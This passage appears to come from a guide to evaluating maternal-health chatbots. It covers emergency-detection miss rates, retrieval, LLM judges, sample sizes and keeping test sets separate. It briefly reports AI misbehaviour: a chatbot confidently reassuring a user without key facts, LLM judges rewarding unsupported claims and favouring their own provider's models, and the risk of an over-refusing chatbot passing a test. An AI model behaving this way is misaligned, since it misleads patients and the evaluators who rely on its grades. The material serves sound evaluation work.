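Like Kim and colleagues, the developers tested each stage separately. Scores from 1 to 3 run from best to worst.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency routing | 150 written cases, 90 of them urgent | 78 of 90 caught, 9 false alarms among the other 60 |
| Routing by language | 150 cases per language | 91.1% of urgent cases caught in English, 88.9% in Hindi, 85.6% in Assamese |
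| Retrieval | 100 machine-written questions | A passage with part of the answer in the top five for 74% |
| Template replies to real questions | 17 replies, from 781 questions | Experts judged 15 appropriate |
| Whole system, LLM judge | 781 real questions | Correctness of 1.39 |
| Whole system, experts | 59 answers | Correctness of 1.32, with two serious errors |
| Pilot | 29,999 users | 1.14 messages per user in 14 days, against 0.73 for the comparison version |

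In the first test, MATRI missed 12 urgent cases, of which ten needed care that day and two needed it immediately. In the tests by language, it completely missed four of 135 immediate emergencies, three of them in Assamese, and gave another 14 the less urgent label. So 13% of the women in the most danger would not have received the most urgent reply.

The routing test had a much higher share of emergencies than a real service would. In Kenya's PROMPTS service, about 7% of messages contained danger signs. If MATRI made errors at the same rates there as in the test, it would catch 61 of the 70 emergencies in 1,000 messages and raise about 140 false alarms. Only 30% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 90% in the test.

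MATRI sent only four emergency replies to the 781 real questions, whereas a 15% false-alarm rate would have produced more than a hundred. Three experts judged all four appropriate, which is good evidence that MATRI rarely raises false alarms. They also approved 11 of the 13 refusals, but one of the two mistakes was a refusal to answer a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis. Any emergency that MATRI treated as routine would be among the other 764 questions. Experts did not check most of these, so the review is only weak evidence that MATRI rarely misses emergencies.

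In the retrieval test, the top ten passages included an average of only 43% of those relevant to the answer, so an answer about pre-eclampsia might mention headaches but omit the blood-pressure threshold. A general-purpose reordering model did better, with a relevant passage in the top five for 83% of questions. The developers still chose a medical reordering model because it moved danger signs to the top more often on real questions.

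An LLM judge scored the whole system's correctness at 1.52 without retrieval, 1.57 with retrieval and 1.39 with retrieval and emergency routing (lower is better). Jha and colleagues credit the routing for the improvement. But if the same 17 questions triggered templates in this comparison, the templates could have changed the average by at most 0.04, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps different instructions to the model.

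Both serious errors in the expert review involved questions that lacked important information. In one, MATRI reassured a woman as if it knew how far along her pregnancy was. The experts considered neither error a safety concern, but they reviewed only 59 answers, so the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

### How to divide the expert time

The plan below shows one way to use 30 hours. The times per item are assumptions, which a team can replace after a short trial.

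| What clinicians check | Number of items | Minutes each | Clinicians per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency detection | 300 messages | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Answer correctness | 120 answers | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Refusals and missing information | 60 answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Passage relevance | 240 passages | 1 | 1 | 4 |

**Emergency detection** should be tested first because a missed emergency can kill, and a clinician can label a message quickly. At the PROMPTS rate, 300 random messages would contain only about 21 emergencies, so one extra miss would change the measured detection rate by about five percentage points. A better mix is 100 emergencies and 200 real messages, including many that the chatbot treated as routine. MATRI's partners saved time by listing symptom combinations and the right response, which the developers then turned into messages.

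Test messages should look like the ones users send. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,156 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation. Many users typed Indian languages in the Roman alphabet, with spellings such as "Baby ko goindice" for a baby with jaundice. The five best models missed 7.7% of emergencies in Roman script, compared with 6.5% in native scripts, and much more often classified messages in Roman script as containing too little information. A test in standard written Hindi would have missed both this problem and an easy improvement, which was to convert the messages to native script. This raised GPT-4o's F1 from 75.3% to 80.1%.

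**Answer correctness** takes the most time to check because a clinician has to verify every claim and look for omissions. Pairs of questions that differ in one important detail make good use of that time. For the magnesium sulfate rule, one patient could be breathing 14 times a minute and the other 18, both with normal reflexes and urine output. A chatbot that gives both the same advice has not applied the rule. *MamaBench* (2026) contains 217 such expert-written pairs about maternal and child health. Accuracy on the original cases overstated the models' clinical competence by 16 to 28 percentage points.

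A test of **refusals** could be half questions that the chatbot should refuse, because they are outside its scope or missing a vital fact, and half ordinary questions that it should answer. Without the ordinary questions, a chatbot that refuses everything would pass. A team can create questions with missing facts by deleting details from real messages, but a clinician has to check the result. When Afrasyab (2026) automatically cut the second half of users' last messages in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 14 of the 33 shortened messages that he checked were still answerable.

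**Passage relevance** needs the least clinician time, because a trained nurse or a language model can do much of the work. A simple yes or no can hide important differences, however. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, a companion to the MAM-AI paper, uses a score from 0 to 6:

$$\text{score} = D_1 \times (D_2 + D_3 + D_4)$$

The score $D_1$ is 1 if the passage is on the right topic and 0 if it isn't. The other three scores run from 0 to 2 and rate medical content, specific guidance and how much of the passage is useful. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote with the exact doses scored 6, while advice on helping women to take their tablets scored 2. A yes-or-no scale would have counted both as relevant.

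If the search misses the right passages, the team should fix it before paying clinicians to grade the answers. The team should also test the search with real questions. Both Ren and MATRI's developers had a language model write questions from passages, but such questions tend to share the passages' wording, which makes the search look better than it is.

### Can a language model do the grading?

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers for little money, but only a comparison with experts can show whether its grades can be trusted. To choose a judge for MAM-AI, Ren used 6,853 items that physicians had labelled for HealthBench. Each item has a question, an answer, a criterion such as "tells the user to seek urgent care", and a label for whether the answer met the criterion. The last column below covers only items on which the physicians agreed.

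| Judge | Unmet criteria recognised | Met criteria recognised | Agreement with physicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6% | 96.3% | 88.7% |
| Nemotron 253B | 55.3% | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.9% | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.5% | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 70.1% | 71.8% |

A judge that approves everything agrees with the consensus 85.2% of the time, because most answers met most criteria. That agreement rate is higher than those of three of the real judges, even though this judge catches no failures. Overall agreement is therefore nearly useless for choosing a safety judge, and a team should always check what share of the failures the judge found.

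Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which recognised 67.9% of unmet criteria and whose overall pass rate was closest to the physicians'. In a set of 1,000 criteria with a clear consensus, the model would find about 100 of the 148 failures. It would also wrongly mark 136 met criteria as failures, so more than half of the failures it reported would be false alarms. This accuracy may be acceptable for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but not for declaring a chatbot safe.

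A judge that works for one task may not work for another. When Ren tried using gpt-oss-120b to detect hallucinations, it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations and failed the checks Ren had set in advance. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with physicians on each criterion separately, and cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

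MATRI's first judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down honest "I don't know" replies, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated Indian guidelines as errors. The developers improved it by supplying the retrieved passages and instructing it to check claims against them instead of its own knowledge. Its correctness scores were then within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers. But most answers scored near 1, so a judge that gave every answer a 1 might have done nearly as well. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 between the judge and the experts, compared with 0.45 among the experts.

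LLM judges can also be too lenient about false confidence. On 50 answers to messages with missing information, one of Afrasyab's independent clinicians rated 52% as appropriately cautious and the other rated 70%, while the four LLM judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. Judges also tended to favour models from their own provider, so a team should avoid using a model to grade its own answers.

### Correcting a judge's score

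If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate, $q_1$ is the share of good items it passes, $q_0$ is the share of bad items it fails, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated true pass rate. With Ren's judge, $q_1$ is 0.84 and $q_0$ is 0.679. The correction changes a reported pass rate of 80% to 92% and one of 70% to 73%, so a reported gap of 10 points between two chatbots would be 19 points after correction.

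The correction needs many labels when the judge is mediocre. Suppose clinicians label 50 good and 50 bad items to measure this judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' method would then leave a corrected score of about 92% uncertain by almost 20 points either way, however many answers the judge graded. If the clinicians instead graded 100 answers themselves, the uncertainty would be about five points. A small team should therefore rely on its clinicians' grades for the final result, and use the judge to compare early versions and find answers worth checking.

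The judge's error rates can also differ between chatbots, for instance if one writes longer answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small remaining bias can make the worse of two nearly equal systems score higher.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose clinicians find 110 of 120 answers correct, as they did for the retrieval version in the surgical study. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

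$$0.917 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.917 \times 0.083}{120}} = 0.917 \pm 0.049$$

The chatbot's true accuracy is therefore probably between 87% and 97%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable when accuracy is near 100%, gives 85% to 95%. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many answers, or 480.

Comparing two versions of the chatbot takes fewer answers if both respond to the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If a new version corrects eight errors and introduces two, it looks better, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time by chance.

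If clinicians find no dangerous answers in 100, the formula above wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be $(1-r)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is 2.95%, so the upper 95% limit is still about 3%. When no dangerous answers are found, dividing three by the number of answers checked gives approximately this limit. For a service that answers 70,000 questions a year, as ASHABot did in 2025, a 3% rate would mean 2,100 dangerous answers a year.

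These calculations assume a random sample of the questions people will ask. A set of unusually hard cases is good for finding faults, but its error rate doesn't predict the rate in normal use. The team should report results from the two sets separately.

### Why test questions must stay out of development

A test measures how a chatbot handles new questions only if the test questions did not influence its design. Training on the test questions or adding their answers to the retrieval corpus clearly breaks this condition. Using test results to choose between models or prompts also breaks it, though less obviously.

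Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. Some will score higher than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 91% on average, and the team will report a false gain of about six points. In practice, the prompts would fail on many of the same questions, which would make the false gain smaller but not remove it.

Khullar and colleagues used their 300 human-labelled messages to compare four prompts and to choose the best of 20 combinations of three models for labelling the rest of their data. They reported that the winning combination scored an F1 of 89.8% on the same 300 messages. That figure is probably a little too high because those messages were also used to choose the combination, and measuring the excess would require a fresh set of labelled messages.

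Choosing a judge can cause the same problem. The 6,853 labelled items cover only 872 questions, and Ren warns that one part of the benchmark uses these same questions. A judge chosen on them may look more reliable on that part than it would on new questions.

A simple precaution is to divide the labelled questions into two sets before work starts. The team can use the first set as often as it likes to improve the search, instructions and model. One person keeps the second set hidden until the team has finished, then tests the chatbot on it once. Reworded versions of a question should stay in the same set, since they can easily end up in both, as the close paraphrases in the surgical study show. If the chatbot fails the final test and the team fixes the errors, it has used the second set for development, so the next version needs new test questions. Chatbot logs are a good source of these.

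### From good answers to better health

High ratings from clinicians show that a chatbot's answers are good, but patients may still not benefit. A woman correctly advised to go to hospital may have no transport, or may have gone without the advice. AI Consult reduced clinicians' errors in Kenya, but a randomised trial of the tool found no clear effect on treatment failure.

MATRI's pilot randomly assigned users to the retrieval version or the comparison version. Over 14 days, users with retrieval sent 57% more substantive messages, although the share who sent any was similar (21.4% against 20.2%). This suggests that people found the answers worth coming back for. It doesn't show that they attended more check-ups or reached hospital sooner, and some of the extra messages could have come from users trying to get a clearer answer.

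Several of the same partners are now studying a chatbot called e-SAATHI in Assam. Munjral, Rawat and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*, and say only that the chatbot may improve care-seeking and health outcomes.

Evidence for an existing service doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot added later. According to Stanford University's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*, a randomised trial of non-profit Noora Health's programme found better maternal and newborn health practices six weeks after birth. The programme's 20 support staff handle around 10,000 messages a day, and Noora now wants generative AI to take over routine replies. To learn whether mothers do as well with the AI, Noora would have to compare the service with and without it on mothers' health practices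 and the health of mothers and babies, as well as on the quality of the replies.
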